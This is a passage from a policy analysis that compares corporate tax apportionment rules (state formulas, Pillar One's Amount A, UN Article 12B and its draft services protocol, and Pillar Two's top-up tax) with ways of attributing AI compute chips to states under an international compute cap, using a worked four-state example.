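If the formula divided the fleet instead of the profit, with equal weights, 50,000 chips would count toward A, about 31,700 toward C, 16,700 toward D and 1,700 toward B. Apart from rounding, these shares add up to the actual fleet. In the first section, where each state chose its own test, the total was either 310,000 or zero.

However, the shares do not match where the chips are. C hosts 60,000 chips, but only about half would count toward it. Under a cap of 40,000, C could let operators build more. D has no chips to switch off, so if its cap were 10,000, its government could comply only by restricting what its residents buy. Apportioning by sales alone would widen both gaps, because 50,000 chips would count toward D and 20,000 toward C.

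The payroll factor would also make the count depend on work unrelated to computing. If the group bought a call-centre business that raised B's share of payroll from 5% to 30%, B's count would rise to 10,000 chips, although B still had none.

The sales factor again depends on whether a contract is a lease or a service. The Commission's model counts rent from equipment where the equipment is located, and service fees where the customer receives the service. Using sales alone, C would get 20% if all the group's contracts were for services. If they were all leases, C would get 60% and D would get nothing.

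### Why states moved toward sales alone

Including a factor in the formula works like taxing it. Suppose A taxes profit at 15% and C at 25%, both weight the three factors equally, and the group moves 10,000 chips from A to C. C's share of the property rises by ten percentage points, so its share of the profit rises by a third of that, or €400 million. C collects €100 million more and A collects €60 million less. The group therefore pays an extra €40 million a year, or €4,000 for each chip it moved, although its profit has not changed. If C counted only sales, the move would not raise the group's tax there.

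Each state therefore had a reason to drop property and payroll from its formula. The Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favours lower taxes, says the change was meant to benefit production within the state and shift more of the tax to companies from elsewhere. In *Reforming Corporate Taxation in a Global Economy*, Avi-Yonah and Clausing (2007) proposed that the United States tax multinationals according to the share of their worldwide sales made to American customers. They argued that the existing system encouraged companies to report profit in low-tax countries, and a company can move its customers less easily than its profit.

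In *Moorman Manufacturing v. Bair* (1978), the Supreme Court left the states free to choose their own formulas. Moorman, an animal-feed manufacturer in Illinois, had challenged Iowa's sales-only formula. Nearly every other state with a corporate income tax used three factors at the time, so Illinois and Iowa could both tax some of the same profit. The Court upheld Iowa's formula and said that any national rule should come from Congress, which has never imposed one.

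Forty states have since changed their formulas, most commonly from three factors to sales alone (Jaros 2025, *The Impact of Single Sales Factor Apportionment on State Tax Revenues*). In 2022, Texas and Utah counted only sales, while Tennessee still counted other factors but gave sales triple weight (Federation of Tax Administrators, *State Apportionment of Corporate Income*). Kansas moved to sales alone in 2025 (KPMG 2025).

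If each state in the example could choose between equal weights and sales alone, the four shares would again not add up to 100%. If every state wanted a high share, the total would be 133%. Under a compute cap, every state would want a low share, and the total would be 67%, leaving a third of the fleet uncounted.

States changed the formula even after writing it into an agreement. California adopted the three-factor formula in 1966 and later joined a compact that let companies choose that formula. In 1993 the state began counting sales twice for most businesses. Several companies argued in *The Gillette Company v. California Franchise Tax Board* that the compact still gave them the choice. In 2015 the California Supreme Court ruled that the compact did not prevent the state from changing its law. A compute treaty would have to prevent any party from changing the weights alone.

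States also allow exceptions to the formula. Under the Commission's model, a company or tax official may seek another method if the formula does not fairly represent the company's business in the state, and whoever seeks it must prove the case. Arvold and Myers (2026), in *Quarterly State Income Tax Roundup*, report that a California court replaced a sales-only formula with a three-factor one because sales overstated a company's activity in the state. Tax officials use similar powers against companies that inflate their sales factors, according to TaxProf Blog. These exceptions make the formula fairer but bring back the case-by-case disputes it was meant to avoid.

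### Combined reporting

A formula makes internal prices irrelevant only if officials apply it to the whole group rather than to each company separately. Under *combined reporting*, related companies that run a single business (a *unitary business*) add their profits and factors together and exclude transactions with each other.

California extended formulary apportionment to foreign subsidiaries. Container Corporation, an American packaging company, objected that its foreign subsidiaries paid lower wages, so the payroll factor assigned too much of the profit to California. In *Container Corporation v. Franchise Tax Board* (1983), the Supreme Court sided with the state. It compared dividing such a company's income to "slicing a shadow" and considered arm's length pricing imprecise as well.

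The Court also set out an *internal consistency* test, under which the states together must not tax more than the whole profit if they all use the same formula. A formula with equal weights passes, but the test does not prevent double taxation when states use different methods. If only C adopted the formula, it would claim €3.8 billion, while the other states would still claim all but €0.3 billion of the group's profit.

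Foreign governments protested California's method, and Britain threatened to retaliate. California then let groups choose a *water's edge* method that leaves out most foreign affiliates.

Officials who combine a group's income must decide which companies belong to the group. The *OTA Paper Considers States' Experience Regarding Formula Apportionment*, written by US Treasury staff, covers at least eight possible tests, including majority ownership, control and the flow of value between companies. The Council On State Taxation, a business lobby that opposes worldwide combination, also says that worldwide income is hard to calculate and that a state's formula is hard to apply across borders. Counting chips by location would avoid these problems, unless the formula also used payroll or sales.

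### Sales that no state taxes

A formula based only on sales would assign half of the example group's profit to D, but D could not tax it because the group has no permanent establishment there. American tax lawyers call the €6 billion left untaxed *nowhere income*.

Some states use a *throwback rule* for goods, which counts a sale toward the state the goods were shipped from if the seller is not taxable in the buyer's state. For services, the Commission's model has a *throw-out rule*, which removes such sales from the worldwide total. The table applies both rules to the example and treats the chips' location as the place of shipment.

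| Rule, using sales alone | State A | State C | No state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Throw-out | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Throwback | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Under throw-out, only the €12 billion of sales in A and the €8 billion in C remain in the total. Under throwback, D's half is divided according to where the chips are, with 40% going to A and 60% to C.

A compute agreement that counted chips by customer would need a similar rule for customers in states outside the agreement. Otherwise, an operator could remove half its fleet from the count by selling half its chip-hours to those customers. Throwback would work better than throw-out because it would count the chips toward the states that can inspect them. Under throw-out, the states they counted toward would depend on where the operator's other customers were.

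States competing for factories have a reason to abandon throwback, because it raises the tax on companies that ship goods from the state. Nebraska's statute, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, applies its general throwback rule only to tax years that began before 1995.

### Do companies move the factors?

Economists have used the many changes in state formulas to study whether companies respond. Goolsbee and Maydew (2000), in *Coveting Thy Neighbor's Manufacturing*, compared states from 1978 to 1994 and estimated that cutting the payroll weight from a third to a quarter raised manufacturing employment in the average state by about 1.1%. Other states lost jobs, and the national effect was close to zero.

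Clausing (2016), in *The U.S. State Experience Under Formulary Apportionment*, found much smaller effects. She estimated how changes in tax rates, formula weights and other rules between 1986 and 2012 affected employment, investment and sales. With adequate controls for other differences among states, none of the three was sensitive to corporate tax policy. In an earlier version of the study, Clausing noted that this was especially true in recent years, although the policies had important effects on tax revenue.

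The two studies cover different periods, so they do not directly contradict each other, but Clausing's result makes a large response to the formula seem unlikely. Jaros instead studied taxable income, which tended to rise at first when a state began apportioning by sales alone, but his comparisons with other states cast doubt on whether the new formula caused the rise.

This evidence is a limited guide to how companies would respond to a compute cap. State corporate tax rates are mostly below 10%, so a company may save little by moving a factory. Once a state reaches its cap, however, an operator cannot add more chips there at any price. Companies would have a much stronger reason to build elsewhere, or to route sales through a reseller in a state with room under its cap.

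### Europe's attempts and Canada's formula

In 2011 the European Commission proposed a *common consolidated corporate tax base* (CCCTB). A group would have pooled its EU profits, and member states would have divided them by assets, labour and sales, with equal weight on each. Half the labour factor was payroll and half was the number of employees, which reduced the effect of wage differences such as those in the Container case. The plan never won the member states' unanimous support, even after the Commission relaunched it in 2016.

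The Commission replaced the plan in 2023 with *Business in Europe: Framework for Income Taxation* (BEFIT), as reported in International Tax Review's *EU issues BEFIT proposal to replace deadlocked CCCTB*. BEFIT would apply to groups with yearly turnover of at least €750 million. It postponed the choice of a formula, and during a transition period each company's share of the group's profit would depend on its average taxable results over the previous three years. Profit that a group had shifted into a low-tax state would therefore largely stay there.

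The European Parliament backed BEFIT in November 2025 by 370 votes to 160, with 107 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Business in Europe*. Parliament, whose role here is only advisory, asked for a formula with factors, including one for significant economic presence. The European Commission replied in its *Follow up to the European Parliament legislative resolution* (2026) that a formula "could be a promising way forward", but it kept the transition period, during which it would study possible factors and weights. The Swedish, Maltese and Irish parliaments had formally objected to the proposal, RegFollower reported.

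BEFIT has made little visible progress since. The Council of the EU's *ECOFIN report on tax issues* (2026), which finance ministers approved in June, lists BEFIT neither among the main tax proposals under negotiation nor among the four that the Commission planned to withdraw. That month the European Commission (2026) presented a tax package focused on simplifying existing rules. *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (Bonini, 2026) reports that in November the Commission withdrew eighteen proposals from various policy areas, including a stalled one on energy taxation.

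Canada's provinces, by contrast, have long shared a formula. For most companies, it weights payroll and revenue equally, and only provinces where the company has a permanent establishment receive a share. The federal government collects corporate income tax for most provinces, which gives them a reason to keep common rules. Quebec and Alberta collect their own but use essentially the same formula. A compute agreement would have no central collector unless the parties created one.

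The Canadian formula applies to one company at a time, so groups can still shift profit between affiliates. Mintz and Smart (2004), in *Income Shifting, Investment, and Tax Competition*, estimated that the taxable income of companies able to shift profit was about twice as responsive to provincial tax rates as that of comparable companies. The formula also leaves out property. If it were applied to the whole example group without the permanent establishment condition, C would get only 17.5%, although it has 60% of the chips.

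### A formula for compute

A formula's main attraction is that it divides everything exactly once if all parties use it. It is also simple to calculate and gives little weight to legal title. Governments have borrowed the idea for narrower purposes. The US Treasury proposed a cost formula for cloud income, Amount A bases its allocation on sales, and Pillar Two uses employees and tangible assets to share out one of its taxes.

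The weights on property, payroll and sales have no technical justification. Nobody can show that payroll produces exactly a third of a company's profit, so states bargain over the weights or choose those that suit them. The case for a formula is also weaker for chips than for profit. States apportion profit by formula because they cannot observe where a joint profit arises, but inspectors can see where a chip is. A formula for chips is therefore useful mainly if the parties want to give a share to both the states that host the chips and the states where the customers are.

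Such a formula would not need payroll, which says little about computing. Three other factors are closer to what the agreement would limit.

| Factor | How inspectors could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips, weighted by performance | Site visits, serial numbers and purchase records | Operators may hide sites or move chips between counts |
| Power capacity | Grid connections, electricity meters and satellite images | Newer chips do more computing with the same power, and other servers use power too |
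| Chip-hours by customer | Providers' usage logs and contracts | Providers hold the records, and the customer may be a reseller |

Power capacity would work better as a check on the chip count than as a factor of its own. If each chip and its cooling needed 1.4 kilowatts, the 60,000 chips in C would draw 84 megawatts at full load. An operator that reported only 30,000 chips would have to explain the other 42 megawatts.

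American tax rules already cover equipment that moves. The Multistate Tax Commission's model (2023) divides certain rental income from movable equipment among states according to the number of days the equipment spent in each. It normally averages property values at the beginning and end of the year, but officials may require monthly averages. For compute, daily or monthly averages would stop an operator from moving chips out of C just before an annual count. The model also has special rules for airlines, railroads and trucking companies, which locate mobile equipment by physical measures such as aircraft departures and miles travelled.

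If installed chips and chip-hours each had half the weight, 35,000 of the group's chips would count toward A, 40,000 toward C and 25,000 toward D. B would get none, regardless of who held title. This might be a reasonable way to share revenue or access to computing, since D would gain something for its customers and C for its data centre. It would be harder to enforce as a cap, because D cannot inspect or switch off any of the 25,000 chips attributed to it.

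Governments would also disagree about the weights. Moving ten percentage points of weight from installed chips to chip-hours would add 5,000 chips to D's count, taking 4,000 from C's and 1,000 from A's. Under a cap, A and C would favour that change and D would oppose it. Their positions would reverse if the agreement shared out revenue instead.

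## Assigning revenue to the customer's state: Pillar One and the UN services protocol

A formula based on sales alone would assign half of the example group's profit to State D, but under existing treaties State D cannot tax that profit unless the group has a permanent establishment there. Amount A of Pillar One and the UN's planned protocol on cross-border services are meant to remove that requirement. Both need rules for deciding where a customer uses a service, and a compute agreement that counted chips toward the customer's state would need them too.

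### Amount A step by step

*The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, a draft treaty the OECD published in 2023, covers groups with yearly revenue above €20 billion and a pre-tax profit above 10% of revenue. A group that was outside the rules in the previous two years must also have passed the profit test in at least two of the previous four years and on average over five years. The treaty exempts oil, mining and regulated financial services. If a group's overall margin is too low, a division that reports its own figures can still qualify, so the rules could apply to the cloud business of a low-margin retailer.

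The example group easily qualifies, with revenue of €40 billion and a margin of 30%. An AI developer that had the same revenue but made a loss would not qualify, regardless of how many chips it used.

A state then needs nexus, which it has if the group earns at least €1 million a year from customers there, or €250,000 if the state's economy is smaller than €40 billion. The group does not need an office, staff or a server in the state. A, C and D pass, but B fails because the group has no customers there.

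The group next assigns all its revenue to states under detailed sourcing rules. Each state with nexus may tax a share of the profit in proportion to its share of that revenue. For State D:

D's share = 25% × (P − 10% × R) × (R_D ÷ R)

P is the group's worldwide profit, R its worldwide revenue and R_D its revenue from D. Profit equal to 10% of revenue, €4 billion, stays under the existing rules as a normal profit. A quarter of the remaining €8 billion is €2 billion. D accounts for half the revenue, so it may tax half of that €2 billion, or €1 billion. A's share is €0.6 billion and C's €0.4 billion.

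These amounts can shrink, because some market states already tax part of the group's high profits. Under a *safe harbour* for marketing and distribution profits, the group estimates how far its existing profit in a state exceeds a normal return on its equipment and payroll there. It then subtracts a percentage of the excess, usually 35%, from the state's share of Amount A. Under the internal prices used earlier, A already taxes €9.7 billion of profit. A normal return there could not exceed €4 billion, so the excess is at least €5.7 billion and the deduction about €2 billion. This reduces A's €0.6 billion share to zero. C would keep most or all of its share, and D would keep its full €1 billion because the group reports no profit there.

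The deduction makes sense for profit that A already taxes under other rules. In a chip count, the same deduction would leave chips out of the total unless the agreement had already counted that many toward A.

A compute agreement could more easily copy Pillar One's filing procedure. A multinational group would calculate every state's share in a single return and file it with one tax authority, usually the one in its parent company's state, and that authority would send it to the others. If operators declared their chips this way, each government would see the same division of the same fleet, and two states could not unknowingly count the same chip.

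### Where a customer uses a cloud service

The sourcing rules differ by type of revenue. Revenue from finished goods arises in the state where the final customer receives them, and revenue from online advertising arises where the viewer is. Half of a marketplace's fee arises in the buyer's state and half in the seller's. Cloud computing has no separate rule. OECD factsheets (2023) list it among online services, and under the convention's general rule for services, revenue arises where the customer uses the service.

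To find that place, the group must look for *reliable indicators*, meaning information that points to a state and that the group has some reason to trust. For example, the group may use the information in its own business, or an outside firm may have collected it for its own purposes. If the group has no reliable indicator, it uses an *allocation key*, which spreads the revenue among countries according to general statistics.

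| Customer of a cloud service | Indicators listed in the convention | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Billing address, user profile, telephone country code | Each country's share of world GDP |
| Large customer | Customer's own report, place of use named in the contract | Where multinationals from the customer's home country employ their staff |
| Reseller | Final customer's location, or the reseller's if it sells only there | Each country's share of world GDP |

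A customer is large if it pays more than €20 million a year and is among the group's 200 biggest customers for such services, or if it pays more than €100 million. The staff statistics are totals for all large multinationals based in a country, so they may differ greatly from the customer's own workforce. If the customer's home country publishes no such statistics, half the revenue goes to that country and the rest is divided among other countries in proportion to their GDP.

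The fallbacks assign every euro of revenue to some state, and the shares add up to the group's total. The rules therefore meet the first two tests for an attribution rule, counting everything and counting nothing twice. But the result can be very inaccurate. If D had 2% of world GDP and the group assigned all its revenue by GDP, D's share of Amount A would fall from €1 billion to €40 million, even though its customers had bought just as much.

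The convention limits this risk by requiring a group to look for a better indicator first and to exclude countries where it could not have earned the revenue. In the first years, however, groups could use the keys without restriction. Negotiators evidently expected that even companies with more than €20 billion in revenue would need time to learn where customers used their services.

### Resellers, private networks and multinational customers

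Suppose a reseller in B buys €4 billion of computing from the example group and sells all of it to customers in D. The group needs the final customers' location, normally from the reseller. It may use the reseller's own location only if the reseller is contractually limited to that market or it is otherwise reasonable to assume that the reseller's customers are there. All €4 billion counts toward D if the reseller reports truthfully, but the GDP key gives D only €80 million if the reseller reports nothing.

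The reseller rule applies only to companies that pass the same service on. An AI company that rents chips to run a chatbot sells something different, so it counts as the customer under the convention. The cloud provider would use the AI company's report or contract to decide where the service was used, but it is unclear from the text whether that place is the company's offices, the data centre or the homes of the chatbot's users.

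A *virtual private network* (VPN) routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so a person in D can appear to be in A. This affects online advertising, for which the convention lists the device's internet address as an indicator. The list for cloud services omits that address, and a subscriber in D who pays with a card registered there would still count toward D. But a provider could use internet addresses if it relied on them in its business. The convention does not rank the indicators, so the group would have some choice when two of them pointed to different states.

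Revenue from large multinational customers is harder to assign. The AI developer in D, for example, pays €2 billion a year for 5,000 chips in C. If its contract names D as the place of use, the whole amount counts toward D. If neither the contract nor the developer provides a location, the group uses the staff statistics. If multinationals based in D have 60% of their employees there, €1.2 billion counts toward D and the rest toward other countries, even if all of this developer's engineers are in D.

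The distinction between leases and services matters here too. Under the convention, revenue from leasing physical equipment arises where the equipment is. If the developer's contract were a lease, the €2 billion would count toward C, where the chips are. Officials must look at the substance of a contract instead of its legal form, which guards against misleading labels but requires a judgement about each large cluster. If the equipment is or may be in international waters, the revenue arises at the customer's location instead. Leased chips on a ship on the high seas would therefore count toward the customer's state, although a purely territorial test would assign them to no state.

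### The American veto

In the OECD's *Outcome Statement on the Two-Pillar Solution* (2023), members of the Inclusive Framework aimed to sign the convention by the end of 2023 and bring it into force in 2025. Brazil, Colombia and India still objected to parts of the text, including the safe harbour. The rule on ratification was a larger obstacle.

The convention can take effect only if at least thirty states ratify it and those states together hold at least 600 points. Each state's points roughly follow the number of covered groups with a parent there. The United States has 486 points and the other seventeen jurisdictions with points have 513 in total, so the convention cannot take effect without the United States. No other state can block it alone. Even without China and Hong Kong, which together hold 182 points, the remaining states would have 817.

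Amount A gives market states a new right to tax, so other states must give up tax on the same profit to avoid taxing it twice. The threshold had a practical purpose because market states generally have to reduce their own claims if a state that owes this relief stays outside the convention. If state A owed 80% of the relief for the example group and did not join, state D could tax only €0.2 billion of its €1 billion, provided that the two states had an ordinary tax treaty. In the first two years, the reduction would apply even without a treaty.

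On 20 January 2025, President Trump declared in a memorandum that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. Ratification had already looked doubtful because a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Amount A is still not in force at the end of 2026. By the end of October, Inclusive Framework members had asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. The convention would have required its parties to drop their digital services taxes, so its failure removed one of the main reasons governments had to give them up.

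A compute treaty with a similar threshold would have a similar problem. The United States has about 54% of the world's data centre capacity, according to the estimate Richardson and colleagues used. If the treaty required ratification by states hosting 60% of capacity, the United States could block it alone. A lower threshold would remove the formal veto, but the treaty might then leave out most of the compute it was meant to limit.

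### Article 12B: a bilateral alternative

Many developing countries wanted a simpler rule with no €20 billion threshold. Eversheds Sutherland's *First to finish* reports that the UN Tax Committee completed a new article for the UN Model in April 2021. The committee's *Tax consequences of the digitalized economy* (2021) presents it as Article 12B, which covers income from automated digital services, including cloud computing.

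Under Article 12B, a state may tax the income if the payer is resident there, or if a foreign company's permanent establishment there bears the payment, as the UN Tax Committee (2021) explains. By default, the state taxes the gross payment at a rate the two governments negotiate. The provider may instead choose to pay the state's ordinary tax rate on an estimated profit:

Taxable profit = 30% × profit margin × local revenue

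For the example group in D, this is 30% × 30% × €20 billion, or €1.8 billion. If D's tax rate were 25%, it would collect €450 million. A 2.25% tax on gross revenue would raise the same amount. The group would therefore choose to be taxed on the estimated profit whenever the negotiated gross rate was above 2.25%.

The table compares the profit that D could tax under each rule.

| Rule | Calculation | D's taxable profit |
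|---|---|---|
| Ordinary treaty, no permanent establishment | None | €0 |
| Amount A | 25% × (€12 billion − €4 billion) × 50% | €1.0 billion |
| Article 12B, estimated profit | 30% × 30% × €20 billion | €1.8 billion |
| Sales-only formula | 50% × €12 billion | €6.0 billion |

The gap between Amount A and Article 12B depends on the profit margin. At a margin of 10%, Amount A would give D nothing, while Article 12B would still let it tax 3% of local revenue. The 25% and 30% used in the two rules are compromises, and neither measures the share of profit that customers in D create.

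Article 12B also assigns income by the payer's residence, which is usually easier to establish than the place of use, the test under Amount A. But a multinational customer can choose which of its companies pays. The article is only a model, so it changes an existing treaty only if both governments renegotiate that treaty. State A, home to the group's parent, has little reason to agree unless D offers something in return.

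### The UN draft protocol

A multilateral treaty could make that change without each pair of states having to negotiate it separately. On 20 July 2026 the UN published a draft of its services protocol. According to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026), the protocol applies to service fees, insurance premiums and automated digital services, again including cloud computing. States that join could not make reservations. The maximum tax rates are still blank in the draft.

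The draft gives more states a claim than Article 12B does. Frederik Heitmüller of ICTD, a research centre on tax in developing countries, compared the two texts. For ordinary service fees, a state could have a claim if the payer or consumer is resident there, the provider performs the service there, or the customer deducts the fee from its taxable profit there. For digital services, a state could also have a claim if end users are located there or users generate data there.

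These connections can be with different states. Suppose the AI developer in D pays its €2 billion through a finance company in B, and the people who use its chatbot are in C. B could claim the fee as the payer's state, D as the consumer's state and C as the end users' state. If each taxed the gross payment at 10%, they would collect €600 million, the group's entire profit on the contract. A compute agreement with the same rules would again count the 5,000 chips three times.

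Heitmüller sees a loose hierarchy in the draft's wording but doubts that it would prevent such overlaps. He suggests that negotiators look to Amount A's sourcing rules and consider minimum thresholds for each connection. *Nations Concerned By Nexus For Service Fees In UN Tax Pact* (Pinner 2026) reports that several governments raised the same concern in August. A compute agreement could solve the problem by ranking the connections. The chips would count toward the end user's state if the provider can identify it, and otherwise toward the customer's state. Governments would still disagree about the ranking, because it would determine which state's total includes the chips.

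The provider could also choose to pay tax on its net profit. The draft replaces Article 12B's fixed formula with a "reasonable allocation" of the profit from the relevant business, taking into account the state's share of gross revenue. If officials divided the example group's profit in proportion to revenue, D could tax €6 billion of it, more than three times the amount under Article 12B. But the phrase allows other results, and the provider would probably not choose this option if the gross tax were lower.

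Heitmüller sees two weaknesses in the net option. A provider with a few employees in a state might owe tax there only on the income those employees generated, which could be a small part of its sales. The draft also uses the profit of the company that provides the service, whereas Article 12B refers to the profit of its whole group. If the example group sold to D through a company with a 2% margin, a proportional division would leave D with only €400 million to tax. In its *Submission to Workstream II on Taxation of Income from Cross-Border Services* (2026), the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, asks for more work on dividing net profit by formula.

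### Old treaties and the Nairobi session

The protocol's effect would depend on existing tax treaties. Heitmüller calculates that these treaties cover 81% of cross-border service imports by value, but only 11% of imports by low-income countries. If the protocol applied only between countries without a treaty, it would not affect most of this trade. The July draft leaves open whether it would be limited in this way until negotiators settle the corresponding article of the framework convention.

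That dispute has continued all year. An earlier draft of the framework convention would have committed governments to renegotiate treaties that conflicted with its article on fair taxing rights, but the July draft dropped this wording. According to the Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026), Germany welcomed the change in August, while the African Group argued that the article no longer contained a commitment and planned to resubmit its own text. The July draft also added the location of users and data to the list of connections that can justify a right to tax. This would help D, whose claim is based entirely on its customers.

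Governments were still far apart on taxing rights and existing treaties when the August session ended, according to PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026). The Nairobi session has not visibly settled either issue. The Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page updated during the talks, describes debates on 3 and 4 December about harmful tax practices, disputes and exchange of information, all under the framework convention. At the end of the first week, Ireland, speaking for the European Union's 27 members, asked that the protocols be optional and that no state's existing commitments change without its explicit agreement. On those terms, a state could join the framework convention without letting D tax its cloud companies.

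With the United States out of the talks, Heitmüller thinks net exporters of services have the least direct reason to join the protocol, although it could bring their companies lower gross tax rates and more certainty. Under a compute cap, by contrast, counting compute by the customer's state would suit the countries that host chips for foreigners.

### Taxing tokens where people use them

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a *token tax*, a surcharge on the tokens a customer buys to use an AI model. At a 10% rate, an AI company that billed $1 would owe the government $0.10. The tax would go to the state where people use the tokens, so countries with few chips would also receive revenue. It would apply only to sales to final consumers, so a chatbot sold to other businesses would be exempt.

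An AI company could understate its sales, because outsiders cannot see how a model produced its answer. Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud provider that runs the model responsible for checking. The provider would first try to verify the token count from outside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard charge based on average use. If that also failed, it would carry out an audit with access to the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues note that large cloud providers already record how much computing a customer uses and whether it is for training or running a model. A company that is both cloud provider and AI developer would have to check itself, which weakens the safeguard.

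Tokens would be a poor unit for counting compute. The same sentence can produce different numbers of tokens in different models and languages, and a large model needs far more compute per token than a small one. Irwin and colleagues also discuss a tax on *FLOPs*, the individual calculations a chip performs. FLOPs are closer to what a compute agreement would measure. They consider this tax as easy to audit as a token tax but more likely to discourage innovation.

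A token tax would miss much of the computing that an agreement might want to limit. Training a model produces no tokens for sale, and the exemption for business customers would exclude much of the rest. Companies that run models on their own hardware are another problem, which Irwin and colleagues leave to future research. Their audits mainly concern how many tokens a model processed, so a tax authority would need separate evidence of where the user was.

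### Could a provider locate every chip-hour?

Cloud providers know a good deal about their customers, but what they know depends on the product.

| Use of the chips | What the provider can normally record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Its own chatbot | Account, payment details, internet address | Real location of users who hide it |
| Model access sold to another company | The company and the tokens it buys | The company's own users |
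| Virtual machines or a dedicated cluster | The company, the hours and the type of work | The company's own users |
| Training the provider's own models | The whole training run | Any customer whose location could count |

One chip can serve users in several states at once, so even complete records would not place each chip-hour in a single state. The provider could split the chip's time among states in proportion to the tokens each state's users received, adjusted for the size of the model. If users in D received half of the tokens from identical models, half the chip-hours would count toward D. This gives a reasonable estimate for a large fleet over a month, though an inspector could not confirm it by looking at the chips.

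Training has no such solution. Amount A divides revenue that does not come from customers among states in the same proportions as revenue that does. If a compute agreement copied that rule while 40,000 of the example group's chips were training the parent's own models, half of those chips would count toward D, even though nobody in D had ordered the training or could stop it. It would make more sense to count them toward the state where they are located, or the state where staff direct the training.

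A group also has more reason to misreport a customer's location under a cap than under a tax. Amount A assigns the customer's state only five cents of the example group's profit for each euro of revenue. Moving the €2 billion contract on paper from D to a state with a tax rate ten percentage points lower would therefore save the group €10 million a year, which may not justify the risk of a false report. If D had reached its compute limit, the same false report could determine whether the group could serve the customer at all.

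This test is most practical for large customers, because the provider already knows which company signed the contract. An agreement could set a size threshold, as the American export rule of November 2026 does. For each customer above it, the agreement could require proof of the ultimate parent and count that customer's chips toward the parent's state. The remaining chips could count toward their host state, so providers would not have to trace millions of individual users.

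## Pillar Two: an order of claims so that no profit goes uncounted

Amount A needed a treaty that the United States could block. Pillar Two, the other half of the 2021 package, needs no treaty because governments write its model rules into their own law. Under these rules, a group with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on its profit in every state where it operates. Governments don't have to adopt the rules, but those that do must follow the common template, and all members of the Inclusive Framework accept that others may apply it. The template also sets the order in which other states may collect the tax if a low-tax state does not. A compute agreement could use a similar order for chips that a host state does not report.

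### The calculation for State B

The formulas are in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021), usually called the Model Rules. A group adds up the profits and income taxes of all its companies in one state and then calculates:

Effective rate = taxes ÷ profit

Top-up rate = 15% − effective rate

Excess profit = profit − exclusion for payroll and tangible assets

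Top-up tax = top-up rate × excess profit

The exclusion is 5% of payroll costs plus 5% of the book value of tangible assets in the state, with more generous terms in the early years. The OECD's *Consolidated Commentary to the Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (2023)* (2024) justifies it on the grounds that staff and equipment are harder to move than intangible assets. The exclusion exempts an ordinary return on staff and equipment, so the tax falls mainly on profit that a group can shift easily.

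In the transfer pricing example, the subsidiary in B earned €2 billion a year by leasing the chips to the parent. Suppose B taxes this profit at 5% and the group's worldwide payroll is €4 billion, of which 5% is in B.

| Step | Result for State B |
|---|---|
| Profit | €2,000 million |
| Tax paid | €100 million |
| Effective rate | 5% |
| Top-up rate | 10% |
| Exclusion for payroll | €10 million |
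| Exclusion for chips | €0 |
| Excess profit | €1,990 million |
| Top-up tax | €199 million |

None of the chips are in B, so they do not reduce the tax. If the subsidiary ran all 100,000 in B itself, earned the same profit and carried the chips at an average book value of €7 billion, the exclusion would grow by €350 million and the top-up tax would fall to €164 million.

Prices within the group still matter. If A taxes profit at 25%, moving €1 billion from A to B would save the group €200 million without Pillar Two and €100 million with it. The minimum tax therefore halves the saving from shifting profit in this case but does not remove it.

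The rules also cover companies that are resident nowhere, as Apple's Irish subsidiaries once were. They treat each stateless company as if it were the only company in a separate state, so the group cannot average that company's low tax rate with the higher rates of its other companies.

### Who collects the €199 million

State B may collect the money itself through a *domestic top-up tax*. Other states subtract what B charges, which usually leaves them nothing to collect. If B has no such tax, A can charge the parent company under the *income inclusion rule*. If A does not have that rule, a state further down the chain of ownership that does can charge an intermediate holding company located there.

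The *undertaxed profits rule* covers whatever remains. It lets other states where the group has companies collect the tax, for example by refusing those companies deductions for some of their costs. They divide the amount by a key, a small case of formulary apportionment:

State's share = 50% × (employees there ÷ employees in all states with the rule) + 50% × (tangible assets there ÷ tangible assets in all states with the rule)

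The key leaves out states without the rule, because they would not collect their share. If C were the only state with the rule, it could collect the full €199 million. At a tax rate of 25%, that would mean disallowing €796 million of the local affiliate's €2 billion in costs. D could collect nothing, because the group has only customers there.

| Rules in force | B collects | A collects | C collects | Group pays |
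|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax in B | €199 million | €0 | €0 | €199 million |
| None in B, income inclusion rule in A | €0 | €199 million | €0 | €199 million |
| None in B or A, undertaxed profits rule in C | €0 | €0 | €199 million | €199 million |
| None anywhere | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

As long as one of these states applies its rule, the group pays the same amount. B therefore cannot attract the group by forgoing the tax, because another government would collect it. The parent's state has a similar reason to collect the tax, because the undertaxed profits rule also applies to low-taxed profit there. If A taxed the parent at only 10% and had no domestic top-up tax, C could collect part of the difference between that rate and the minimum.

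Governments have responded much as this reasoning predicts. By 18 May 2026, 50 jurisdictions had completed the OECD's initial qualification process for a domestic top-up tax and 44 for an income inclusion rule (RegFollower, 2026). The first returns were due on 30 June. Ireland, long known for its low corporate tax, expects the 15% rate to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, asks whether these gains mean the system is working or whether such places will now compete for companies in other ways, such as new tax incentives.

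The Model Rules are meant to prevent a state from claiming the tax without really collecting it. A domestic top-up tax does not qualify if the government gives companies related benefits in return. If a group challenges the tax in court, other states do not subtract the disputed amount until the group has paid it and dropped the challenge. Under the undertaxed profits rule, a state normally receives no new share of a group's tax until it has collected its earlier share.

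### Which state B's chips count for

The subsidiary in B owns 60,000 chips located in C. These chips count for neither state under the asset exclusion, but they count for B under the allocation key for the undertaxed profits rule.

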